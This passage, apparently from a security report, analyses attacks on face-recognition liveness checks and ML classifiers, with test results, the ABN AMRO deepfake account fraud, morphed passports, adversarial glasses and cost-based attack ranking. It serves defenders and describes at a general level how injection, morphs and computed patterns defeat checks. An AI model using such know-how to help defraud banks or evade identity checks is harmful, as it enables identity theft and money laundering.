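| Near-infrared camera | It records how the surface reflects light that people can't see | Find a material that looks like skin in infrared |
| Depth sensor | It measures the distance to many points on the face | Build something shaped like the face |

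Extra sensors provide stronger evidence, but an operator can use them only if it controls the device. A bank whose app has to run on thousands of phone models can't count on a depth sensor. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) explains that some border posts and passport offices also rely on software because they receive pictures from ordinary cameras.

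Prompts work well against recordings, but an attacker with the right software can now make someone else's face copy his own movements as he makes them. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its certification tests in 2023. Every check in the table also assumes that the images come from the real camera, which is false in an injection attack (covered in the next section).

### The masks that opened an iPhone X

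Apple's iPhone X, released in November 2017, projected more than 30,000 infrared dots onto a face to measure its depth, and also took an infrared picture. *Wired* spent thousands of dollars on lifelike masks but could not unlock the phone with them. About a week after the phone's release, the Vietnamese security company Bkav demonstrated a mask that unlocked it. The mask had a 3D-printed frame, a silicone nose and printed pictures of the eyes, and its materials cost about $150. It would not have fooled a person, but it only had to resemble the owner to the phone's sensors. Gilmer and colleagues cite *Wired*'s report on Bkav's mask as a successful unconstrained attack.

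Sceptics pointed out that the phone updates its record of the owner's face when someone enters the right passcode after a close but failed match, so it might have learned to accept the mask. Bkav then showed a second mask unlocking a phone on which the owner had only just registered his face.

The demonstrations are old and do not show how a current phone would respond. Even in 2017, an ordinary phone thief could hardly have used the method, because he would have needed detailed measurements of the owner's face and would have had only five tries. Bkav thought business leaders and politicians were more likely targets than ordinary users.

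### Counting the two errors

Part 3 of the standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines an error rate for each side of the decision:

- attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = fakes of one type that the check accepts as genuine ÷ all fakes of that type
- bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine users whom the check rejects as fakes ÷ all genuine users

Suppose a laboratory tests the bank's liveness check with 1,000 genuine customers and 150 fakes of each of three types. The figures are invented.

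| | Shown | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 150 | 0 accepted | APCER 0% |
| Videos on a screen | 150 | 3 accepted | APCER 2% |
| Silicone masks | 150 | 60 accepted | APCER 40% |
| Genuine customers | 1,000 | 30 rejected | BPCER 3% |

Overall, the check accepted 63 of the 450 fakes, or 14%. This average doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed, because an attacker can choose the type of fake that works best. It is also easy to manipulate. If the laboratory had tested another 1,000 photographs and the check had rejected them all, the average would have fallen to 4%, even though masks would have worked as well as before. The standard therefore requires a separate APCER for each type of fake.

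A fake that passes the liveness check must still match the victim's face. A photograph nearly always does, but a mask may not be a good likeness. If masks pass the liveness check 40% of the time and the face comparison 50% of the time, and the two results are independent, they succeed in 20% of attempts. FIDO's "impostor attack presentation accept rate" measures how often fakes pass both steps. In 2021, the FIDO Alliance introduced certification levels for this rate, with limits of 15% for the first level and 7% for the second.

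The attack type with the highest error rate isn't always the best choice for the attacker. The gang that opens false accounts earns $500 from each one and spends $20 per attempt. Buying a $150 mask for every victim would raise the cost to $170 per attempt, so the gang would need to succeed 34% of the time to break even and would lose money at 20%. A thief who expects to take $50,000 from one particular customer would still find the mask worth buying.

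The rejection rate matters too, because nearly everyone who uses a check is honest. If 20 of 10,000 applicants show a fake, and the bank catches 19 of them with a BPCER of 3%, it also rejects about 299 honest people. Only 6% of the people it rejects are attackers. A manager who sees mostly complaints from honest customers has a strong reason to loosen the threshold.

### Software that sees only a picture

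For NIST, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attacks of nine types. All the algorithms were passive software that analysed stored pictures and videos, without sensors or prompts. The results for one of the better algorithms, from the company ID R&D, show how much the type of attack matters. Its threshold here is set to reject 1% of genuine images.

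| Attack | Number of images | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, with its edges and the person's hands visible | 1,417 | 0% |
| The same images, cropped to hide the edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% |
| Silicone mask | 207 | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 42% |

The average of the six rates is 16%. If each image counts equally, it is 25%.

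Other algorithms had different weak points. The best one on type 7, from Cyberlink, accepted only 1.2% of those fakes. Type 4 was hard for every algorithm. The best one still accepted 13% of those fakes, and catching 99% of them would have meant rejecting at least 20% of genuine images.

Cropping made every algorithm worse at detecting fakes. One from Idemia, a French identity company, went from accepting no photographs or screens to accepting 2.8%. Some software had evidently learned to recognise the edge of a tablet or a pair of hands as well as the fake face. An attacker can keep the edge and the hands out of the frame by moving the picture closer to the camera.

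Ngan and colleagues initially planned to keep all the attack types secret so that developers could not tune their software to the test. They later named only the types that several developers detected well. Because of this secrecy, the test partly measures how well software detects unfamiliar fakes. However, descriptions of every type were already public, so developers could have trained on similar ones. A fake that nobody has described might be harder to detect.

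Many algorithms did better when they received a video instead of a single frame. To catch 99% of attacks, one algorithm had to reject 19% of genuine stills but only 2% of genuine videos, although the comparison included only 79 attacks. Adding together the scores of four good algorithms also beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. An attacker then needs a fake that fools several algorithms with different weaknesses.

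Software was less effective against concealment, which only 27 of the algorithms tried to detect. With the same silicone masks, the best of these missed 5%, while the best impersonation detector missed none. For type 4, the best concealment detector missed 62% and the best impersonation detector missed 13%. A stadium that bought software tested only on impersonation could greatly overestimate its protection against a disguised fan.

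### The Homeland Security trials

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested complete liveness checks on volunteers, dividing attacks into three classes. The identity company Facephi describes class A as prints and still pictures on screens, class B as paper masks and video playback, and class C as sophisticated fakes that need special equipment and a lot of money.

In 2024 the department tested six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. One system accepted 88% of prints and screens, although the median was 2%. The active systems were better at stopping attackers than at admitting genuine users. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that they rejected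 3.5% to 58.6% of genuine users, so none met the 3% limit.

The newest trial took place in 2025, with six active and 12 passive systems. These counts come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*:

| | Active systems | Passive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 6 | 12 |
| Rejected few enough genuine users | 2 | 8 |
| Accepted few enough fakes | 3 | 1 |

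Most of the passive systems were convenient but insecure. The exception was a system from the American company Paravision, which accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia's active system met every limit too, accepting 3.3% of fakes and rejecting 4.8% of genuine users, but it took 23 seconds per check, compared with 2.3 seconds of processing for Paravision's. Paravision (2026) announced that it had beaten the best active system on both security and user experience. That is true if the best active system is Idemia's, but another active system accepted no fakes and missed the 5% limit for rejecting genuine users by one percentage point.

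A liveness check that blocks expensive fakes can still accept cheap ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from Aware, a US biometrics company, blocked every attack in class C, the expensive kind. But only Paravision's passive system met the overall limit on accepted fakes, so Aware's must have accepted too many prints, screens or paper masks. A buyer who saw only the class C result might assume that Aware's system also blocks simpler attacks.

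Systems that perform well in good light can do worse in poor light. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies that 634 volunteers took in September 2024 with three models of phone. The suppliers had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted a system as adequate if it rejected less than 3% on every phone.

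| Conditions | Adequate systems |
|---|---|
| Office light, with staff helping | 7 of 9 |
| Good light, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 |
| Dim light, with staff helping | 1 of 9 |

One system rejected nobody in office light. In dim light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 but only 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. The study did not test attacks, but Howard and colleagues warn that operators may loosen a system that rejects customers in bad light, and that it will then miss more fakes even in good light.

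### Who gets rejected

Age made the clearest difference in the 2024 trial. The active systems rejected 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. Biometric Update reports that older users did significantly worse in 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type, while differences by gender, race and skin tone were inconsistent. Some older people may find the prompts harder to follow, since few of the passive systems had significant differences between groups. Ngan and colleagues compared passive software's rejection rates by race and sex and found no obvious pattern across algorithms, although individual algorithms varied.

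*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) recruited 3,991 people from five racial and ethnic groups. According to the Digital Government Hub, two of the five products tested were equitable and two performed worse for certain groups. The study covered the whole process, including documents and face matching, so any difference between groups may not come from the liveness check.

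These differences are unfair to honest users and can also help attackers. If a bank lets customers who fail the check answer a few security questions instead, and many older customers fail, staff will come to expect older customers to ask for the questions. A thief can then choose an older person's passport, fail the check on purpose and try to get past the questions.

### What a test certificate covers

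Companies often advertise that their liveness check has passed a laboratory test, and the test's level describes the attacker it assumed. iBeta, an American laboratory, used only simple, readily available methods in the test described in its *CMC ATI PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026), and spent at most eight hours on each type of fake. The people whose faces the testers copied were willing to supply good photographs and videos. Real attackers can get the same help, as the Vietnamese account holders provided it for money.

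For Level 2, the limit is 24 hours per type. iBeta's *Rank One PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) reports that Rank One's system rejected all 750 fakes on one phone, 150 from each of five types. This doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a check accepts 2% of one type of fake, it still has about a 5% chance of rejecting 150 in a row. A gang that made 50 attempts against that check would have a 64% chance of getting at least one fake past it. The gang can also spend weeks on a fake and practise on its own copy of the app.

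### Glasses computed against the model

Masks and photographs copy a victim's face. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could instead wear glasses frames printed with a pattern that exploited errors in the recognition model.

The method grew out of research on changing digital pictures. Given a picture *x*, a network *f* outputs a probability for each person it knows. To make it recognise person *t*, a white-box attacker looks for the change *r* that minimises

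|*f*(*x* + *r*) − *h*ₜ| + *κ*|*r*|,

where *h*ₜ gives *t* a probability of 1 and everybody else 0, |*r*| is the size of the change, and *κ* determines how much size counts. Sharif and colleagues confined the change to the frames, where it could be large, and adapted the method so that the pattern would still work after printing and in front of a camera. A spammer controls every character of his message, but a person wearing glasses can't control the light, the distance or the exact angle of his head.

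Three of the researchers wore the frames. When they only wanted to avoid recognition, they succeeded at least 80% of the time. Impersonation of randomly chosen people was less reliable:

| Wearer | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| White man | Actress Milla Jovovich | 88% |
| South Asian woman | Middle Eastern man | 88% |
| Middle Eastern man | Actor Clive Owen | 16% |

The networks in these physical tests could recognise only 10 or 143 people and picked the most likely one. Making a face pass as one of ten known people is probably easier than making it meet a bank's threshold for matching one passport photograph. The researchers also knew everything about the networks, whose design is now more than a decade old. The success rates therefore describe older systems, but the principle still works on newer models. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes later patterns for face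 masks and medical bandages, which people have ordinary reasons to wear. The mask patterns also worked on commercial systems.

Make-up can carry a computed pattern too. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes one such impersonation method that needs photographs of both the wearer and the person being impersonated, and a separate calculation for each wearer, so attackers could not design one pattern and sell it to everyone. The paper also describes 3D-printed textures worn on the face that can get past both the recognition model and the liveness check, and work better than earlier designs on models the attacker can't inspect.

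### When a better disguise beats the glasses

Gilmer and colleagues objected that an intruder who has to get past a guard as well as the camera would do better with a prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses. If a man's glasses make the system match him to Milla Jovovich's picture, a guard who compares his face with the picture will still stop him.

The objection applies only if the guard makes that comparison. The stadium's guards check only that faces are visible, so they would accept glasses, but a silicone mask might look odd at close range.

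The objection also fails when nobody is watching and the liveness check is good. The bank's app might reject a mask because of its material, but a thief wearing patterned glasses shows it a real face. He still needs a pattern that works on a model he can't inspect, and he has only one or two attempts per passport. For most thieves, a photograph or video is a much easier first try.

A person who wants privacy may care more about deniability than reliability. Sharif and colleagues point out that someone wearing patterned glasses to avoid a shop's cameras could blame the failed match on chance, which is hard to do in a rubber mask. The shop also can't easily forbid glasses. A bank can easily ask customers to take theirs off for a selfie, which defeats patterned frames but not make-up.

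## Feeding in false images and tampering with the reference photo

An attacker who uses a photograph, a screen or a mask has to fool a camera. The passport thief can bypass the camera by making the bank's app accept a video that he prepared earlier, or one that his computer generates as he moves. Other attackers tamper with the reference photo, so that the system compares a real face with a misleading image.

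### Where an attacker can replace the data

In the bank's system, an image travels from the camera through the phone and the network to a server, which compares it with a stored reference and makes a decision. An attacker can insert false data at each of these points.

| Point | What the attacker does | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shows it a photograph, a screen or a mask | A fake object |
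| Device | Makes the app treat a prepared video as the camera's output | A phone or computer that he controls |
| Network | Sends images straight to the server, without using the app as intended | Knowledge of how the app and the server communicate |
| Stored reference | Replaces the bank's photograph of a customer, or gets a misleading one into a passport | An insider, a careless help desk or an accomplice |
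| Decision | Turns "no match" into "match" | Control of the program that decides |

The first row is a presentation attack. The next two are injection attacks, which insert biometric data between the part of the system that captures it and the part that processes it, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

Encryption does little against injection. It protects an honest customer from a stranger on the same network, but here the attacker is the supposed customer and controls the phone, so he can replace the images before the app encrypts them. If the app compares the faces itself and sends the bank only the result, he can also modify the app to report a match every time. The bank can prevent that by comparing the faces on its own server.

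The stored reference needs protection long after the customer opens the account. Suppose a help desk lets callers register a new face after answering a few security questions. A thief who knows the answers can register his own face and then pass every later check, because he really is a live person who matches the record.

### Why a liveness check can miss a replaced video

An injected video has no paper texture, glare or ripples for a liveness check to find, because nobody has filmed a photograph or a screen. If the thief has a genuine recording of the passport's owner, it shows living skin, natural movement and perhaps a pulse. Software trained only on physical fakes is unlikely to reject it.

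Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, told an industry meeting that the best liveness systems easily recognise a video on a screen, and that this gives attackers a motive to bypass the camera. The Homeland Security trials showed that many systems on sale are worse, and an attacker who faces one of them may not need injection.

According to ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*, attackers often use virtual cameras or phone emulators. A virtual camera is a program that other software treats as a camera, and many people use one to change their background in video calls. An emulator imitates a phone on a computer. Both have legitimate uses, so finding one is evidence of an attack but not proof.

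Face-swapping software redraws every frame, which lets an attacker follow an app's prompts. It finds the attacker's face and estimates his expression and head angle. A neural network then draws the victim's features in the same position and blends them into the picture.

### Making injection harder

In device attestation, secure hardware in the phone signs a statement that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified. The bank's server checks the signature before it accepts any images. This stops most emulators and altered apps, but it doesn't help customers who use a web browser on a computer. Some attackers can also feed images into phones that appear unmodified. iProov (2026) reported a 1,151% increase in injection attacks on iPhones in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. This figure is a vendor's count of detected attacks and has the same weaknesses as the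 other growth figures, but it suggests that attackers no longer avoid the iPhone.

Signed capture protects the images themselves. The camera, or hardware directly behind it, signs each picture together with a random number that the bank has just sent. Any later change to the picture makes the signature invalid, and the number prevents the thief from reusing an old recording. The signature proves only that this camera just took this picture, so the thief can still point the camera at a screen, but the picture then shows glare and ripples that an ordinary liveness check can look for. A bank that allows phones without signed capture has to give their owners another way in, which the thief can use too.

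The more unpredictable prompts an app gives, the less likely a recording is to match them all. Suppose the app asks for three head movements, each chosen at random from four. A recording has a 1 in 64 chance of matching, so a gang that made 50 attempts would have about a 54% chance of at least one success. With six movements, the chance per attempt falls to 1 in 4,096, and the gang's chance over 50 attempts falls to about 1%. Honest customers would then have to follow six instructions, and older people already fail active checks more often.

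Adding more prompts doesn't stop a good face swap, but the defender can look for signs of synthesis. The drawn face may flicker between frames, blur when a hand passes in front of it, or have different image noise from the neck and the background. Swapping also takes time. If the app flashes a colour on the screen, the reflection on the face should change almost at once. A delay may be a sign of a swap, though a slow phone can also cause one. A detector trained on last year's face swaps may miss newer ones, much as liveness checks miss unfamiliar masks.

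### What the standards cover

Companies advertise laboratory certificates based on ISO/IEC 30107-3 for their liveness checks. These certificates cover only presentation attacks, so a certified system could reject every mask and still accept any injected video.

The European standards body CEN was the first to fill this gap, publishing *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) in November 2024. Some sources date it to 2025, when national bodies such as Slovenia's adopted it. It is a technical specification, a step below a full European standard, and includes tests of whether a system still accepts legitimate users. It excludes presentation attacks, which ISO already covers, and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms as secure elements. A good result therefore doesn't show that a phone's signing keys are safe, although attestation and signed capture both depend on them.

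In June 2026 the American laboratory iBeta began testing products against the specification, up to Level 3, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a post by the security training company Brightside, notes that US federal identity guidelines have included injection detection as an objective for higher assurance levels since 2025.

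The worldwide standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is still unfinished. ISO formed a joint group from its biometrics and computer security committees because injection involves both subjects, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. Members voted to start the project in December 2024, and the group circulated its first working draft, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the following April. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that the group was building on the European text and would probably score attacks by their complexity. ISO plans to publish the standard in 2027. Until then, buyers who want an independent test of injection detection can ask for a result under the European specification that states the level and the devices tested.

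A separate project, ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* (ISO/IEC 26655), will set out how to test and report deepfake detection. Deepfakes and injection attacks overlap only partly. An attacker can inject a genuine recording of the customer, or can show the camera a deepfake on a screen without injecting anything, so a bank that buys protection against one kind of attack may still be open to the other.

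### The ABN AMRO case

In April 2024 a Dutch member of parliament asked the finance minister about a news report that hackers were copying people's faces to empty their bank accounts. The minister replied in May that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (De Vree and Van Weyenberg, 2024). The following year, a man in Amsterdam used altered selfies to open dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks.

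ABN AMRO let people apply for an account with a picture of an identity document and a selfie. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, some of the documents the man used came from social media. Others came from people who had answered an advertisement on the sales website Marktplaats for a nonexistent flat in Amsterdam. The advertiser had asked them for a copy of their identity document. The man altered pictures of his own face until they resembled the people in the documents.

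The fraud came to light when one application combined a woman's document with a selfie showing a man's face. ABN AMRO investigated and found the other accounts.

At a hearing in March 2026, prosecutors cited 46 accounts. They asked for 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and €6,240 in compensation for the bank. The man denied knowing about the deepfakes, although police had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone and he had sent money to some of the accounts. He said he had taken pictures of himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images.

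DutchNews.nl reported that a judgment was expected on 31 March. According to iProov, the court instead ordered further investigation, then convicted him on 17 June. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), which carries a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, gives the number of accounts as 47 and the sentence as the 30 months that prosecutors had requested, with six suspended. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that the court also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000.

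That compensation comes to about €280 per account, but the harm to other people may have been much greater. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto\`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that the scheme ran for months and that criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things. In this fraud, callers pose as people's bank and persuade them to move their money. A bank that counted only its own losses would spend too little on preventing false accounts.

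Companies that sell security products have drawn firmer technical conclusions than the public evidence allows. According to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026), the bank's identity check accepted the manipulated photographs as correct. iProov blames the lack of advanced liveness detection, a product it sells. Both iProov and Brightside acknowledge that public reports don't reveal how the selfies reached the bank.

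The right defence depends on that missing detail. If the man uploaded picture files, the bank should have required a live capture. If he held altered pictures up to a camera, an ordinary liveness check might have caught them. If he injected them into a live capture, a check designed for physical fakes could have missed them all. *The ABN AMRO Bank Case* (Patishman, 2026), a post by an executive at the identity company Regula, points out that the documents belonged to real people and the selfies started from a real face, so whichever method he used, a defender who expects an entirely artificial person is looking for the wrong thing.

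iProov also reports what police found after stopping the man at a border: envelopes of bank cards and PINs, dozens of fake identity documents, and chats in which he had asked ChatGPT how to get past the bank's security. Brightside stresses that he used the chatbot for research, and made the deepfakes with other software.

A group in Hong Kong used the same method, according to both companies. In April 2025 police there arrested eight people who had merged their own faces with the photographs on 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 of their 44 applications for bank accounts succeeded, a rate of 68%. The invented gang in the earlier examples needed only 12% to break even.

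### Two people in one passport photograph

A fraudster with a willing accomplice can corrupt the reference photo by using a morph, a photograph blended from two faces so that both people match it. Suppose a wanted man finds someone with a clean record who looks a little like him. The accomplice applies for a passport in his own name and submits a morph of the two of them. The wanted man then travels on the passport, which is a genuine document. At the border he presents his own live face to a camera that nobody has tampered with.

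The way face recognition compares people helps explain why this works. Suppose the system scales each face's list of numbers to length 1 and uses the cosine of the angle between two lists as the similarity score. Let *g* be the usual score for two pictures of the same person, and *s* the score for the two accomplices. If the morph's list lies exactly halfway between theirs, it will score

(*g* + *s*) ÷ √(2 + 2*s*)

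against a new picture of either man. With the figures from the bank example, *g* is 0.80, *s* is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.60. The morph scores 0.65, so both men pass. If they looked nothing alike and *s* were 0, it would score 0.57 and both would fail. If *s* were 0.40, it would score 0.72. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore stop the first pair but not the pair who look more alike, and it would turn away more honest travellers. Real morphs don't land exactly halfway, but the calculation shows why a criminal would look for an accomplice who resembles him.

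Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) demonstrated the attack in *The Magic Passport*. They used ordinary image-editing software to blend photographs of two people into a single image, called a morph, and two commercial face recognition programs matched the morphs to both people at thresholds suitable for border control. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! said that one of its members had obtained a real German passport with a morph of that member and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

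NIST has tested morph-detection software, and its August 2025 guidelines compare two approaches. Single-image detection examines only the submitted photograph. The best programs detected up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, but only if they had been trained on morphs made with the same software. With unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. Differential detection also uses a second photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border. The best of these programs detected 72–90% of morphs from a range of software. They are more reliable against new morphing methods, but a passport office that receives applications by post has no second photograph to use.

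False alarms are a problem even for an excellent detector. In an invented example, an office receives 100,000 photographs a year, ten of which are morphs. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send staff about 1,010 photographs, 99% of them genuine. Staff who see so few morphs may start approving everything.

Some countries avoid this by controlling how the photograph is taken. Applicants in Norway and Sweden have their picture taken when they apply in person. Since May 2025 Germany has accepted only digital photographs from the passport office or from a registered photographer, who sends them over a secure connection. The applicant never handles the file, so he would have to bribe a photographer or an official to submit a morph. Morphs in older passports will remain usable until those passports expire, which can take ten years.

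Comparing faces at the counter is a weaker measure. The Dutch government plans to create a legal basis for this check when people apply for or collect passports and identity cards, according to Security.NL's *Kabinet wil biometrische scan bij uitgifte identiteitsbewijs wettelijk vastleggen* (2026). The city of Enschede already requires it at all its civil affairs counters. The check can expose a stranger who tries to collect someone else's passport, but a morph is designed to pass it, since the photograph also matches the accomplice who hands it in.

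### Defences that don't depend on spotting the fake

Controlling the passport photograph works no matter how realistic morphs become. A bank can't control how passports are issued, but it has similar options.

One is to read the passport's chip, which many phones can do when held against the passport. The chip holds the owner's photograph and details, with a digital signature from the issuing country. If a forger changes the photograph, the signature no longer matches. Many chips can also prove they are originals by answering a random challenge with a secret key that never leaves the chip.

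This would probably have stopped the ABN AMRO fraud however good the selfies were, because copies collected from social media and an advertisement for a flat have no chip. ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking* advises people to make such copies harder to misuse by storing them offline and using KopieID, a government app that marks a copy with its purpose. A bank that requires the chip also protects flat-hunters who don't take these precautions.

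Chip reading doesn't help against a thief with the original passport, or against a morphed photo that the issuing country has signed. It also excludes people whose phones or documents don't support it. If the bank lets customers send a picture of the document instead, fraudsters will choose that option, so it might ask people who can't use chip reading to visit a branch.

The bank could also compare new selfies with one another. If every ABN AMRO selfie lay halfway between the man's face and a victim's, two selfies from different accounts would score about 0.58 against each other, under the same assumptions as for the morph. Two strangers would score 0.20. One such match might be a coincidence or two sisters, but dozens of accounts with similar faces should be investigated. The bank would need a legal basis for these searches, and a fraudster could evade them by leaving less of his own face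 in each picture.

| Defence | Copied document and fake selfie | Stolen passport and fake selfie | Morph in a genuine passport | Paid account holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake selfies | Helps if it recognises the fake | Helps if it recognises the fake | No help | No help if he shows his own face |
| Reading the chip | Stops it | No help | No help | No help |
| Taking the photograph at the passport office | No help | No help | Stops it for new passports | No help |
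| Limiting new accounts | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain |

Of the defences in the table, only limits still work when the document and the face are both genuine, as they were when Vietnamese launderers paid people to pass the checks themselves. A bank might cap transfers from an account in its first month, or hold large incoming payments for a day so that victims of phone fraud have time to report it.

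The limit must be tighter if the other checks are weaker. The invented gang pays $20 per attempt. If 20% of its attempts succeed, it loses money at any scale once an account is worth less than $100. If 68% succeed, as in Hong Kong, the bank would have to reduce that value to less than $30, which would make the account nearly useless to an honest newcomer who has to pay rent.

A patient gang can leave its accounts unused until the limits end. But the delay gives the bank another month to notice a mistake like the woman's document with the man's face, and to close the other accounts before any money has passed through them.

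## Ranking the attacks and choosing what to test and defend

A bank can't prepare equally well for photographs, masks, injected videos, morphs and paid account holders, and a mail provider faces just as many kinds of attack. Both have to guess which attacks will come first. The best general guide is to expect an attacker to choose, from the attacks that meet the profit condition, the one that requires the least money, time, skill and risk overall.

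The rule is circular if "cheapest" means whatever attackers turn out to do. To use it, a defender has to estimate each attack's cost first and then check the estimates against real attacks.

### Knocking over the sign

Gilmer and colleagues applied this reasoning when they pointed out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it to fool a self-driving car. An altered sign may not fool a particular car's software, or may work only in some light or from some angles. Signs also fall over in the wind, so cars already need to cope with missing ones. A car that can cope with a missing sign also has some protection against an altered one.

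Researchers had also suggested that a fraudster could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a bank would reverse the payment sooner if the picture of the cheque didn't match the amount, so an ordinary forgery might work better.

The easiest attack may be to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, and many made it easier by increasing the number of errors on ordinary inputs. If hardening a classifier raises its error rate on these inputs from 2% to 5%, an attacker needs 20 tries on average to find an error instead of 50. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog, fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, apparently without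 any knowledge of machine learning.

The mail provider should expect this attack, but the bank can ignore it because an attacker would have to spend far more there. SpamAssassin missed about one spam message in 67 in the older tests described earlier. A language model writes each version of an advertisement for 0.17 cents, so 67 versions cost 11 cents. At the bank, a thief who shows his own face has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a stranger's passport. At the invented price of $20 per attempt, he would spend $200,000 on average to get one account.

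Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a classifier with errors across more of the possible inputs should be easier to fool. In a section giving his own view, Goodfellow replied that the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other classifiers. His example was a method that calculates one small change for each picture. The changed pictures are an extremely small fraction of all possible images, but most undefended classifiers get them wrong.

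Testers can apply Goodfellow's criteria by recording how long each error took to find, whether they can repeat it, and whether it also occurs on a different phone or mailbox.

### Simple tricks against working systems

In much of the research on evasion, a white-box attacker uses gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the score. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence that criminals do this too and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

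They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector was in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. The 100 cropped, masked and blurred pages in NIST's catalogue come from this study, although the catalogue gives the number of uncertain pages as 4,600.

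A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots of legitimate and phishing websites to 470 people. Participants recognised altered pages taken from real attacks more easily than ordinary phishing pages. In pages the researchers altered themselves, added typos made the fraud easier to notice, but a new background picture, a much larger change, did not. A phisher who adds typos to fool the detector therefore loses some victims. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people reading their mail in a hurry would probably miss more.

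Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. All four layers combine machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last, which few events reach. The verdict takes time, and a spammer may never learn which layer stopped him or even that a classifier was involved. An attack that beats the last layer in a laboratory doesn't help a spammer whose account the first layer has already blocked.

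Their third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their expertise in the subject. A criminal who loses income every day his pages are blocked might well prefer the third-place team's method, because time often matters more to him than queries. Researchers seldom measure the time or money an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's work.

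Automated attacks can also succeed with few queries. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) reports that an automated search beat phishing-page detectors with only 30. The task was different, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the contest's 320, but it shows that human experts won't always need fewer queries than software. *SpacePhish Description and Resources* reports that easy changes, made with almost no knowledge of the detector, caused small but statistically significant drops in detection. The same kind of change sometimes cut the confidence of the contest's detectors by more than half.

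Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, has said that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than calculating an evasive input. He said this before AI could do much of that programming, so the cost has probably fallen.

The absence of known gradient attacks is weak evidence that attackers don't use them, because a successful one might leave no trace. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that nobody uses gradients. But documented cases of other sophisticated attacks are often unconvincing too. Raff and colleagues reviewed supposedly real-world examples, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and found that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal and that academics had carried out others without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial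 Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, still relies on the finding by Apruzzese and colleagues and describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical. Defenders should therefore test the simple attacks first but keep the others on the list.

### When calculating the attack paid

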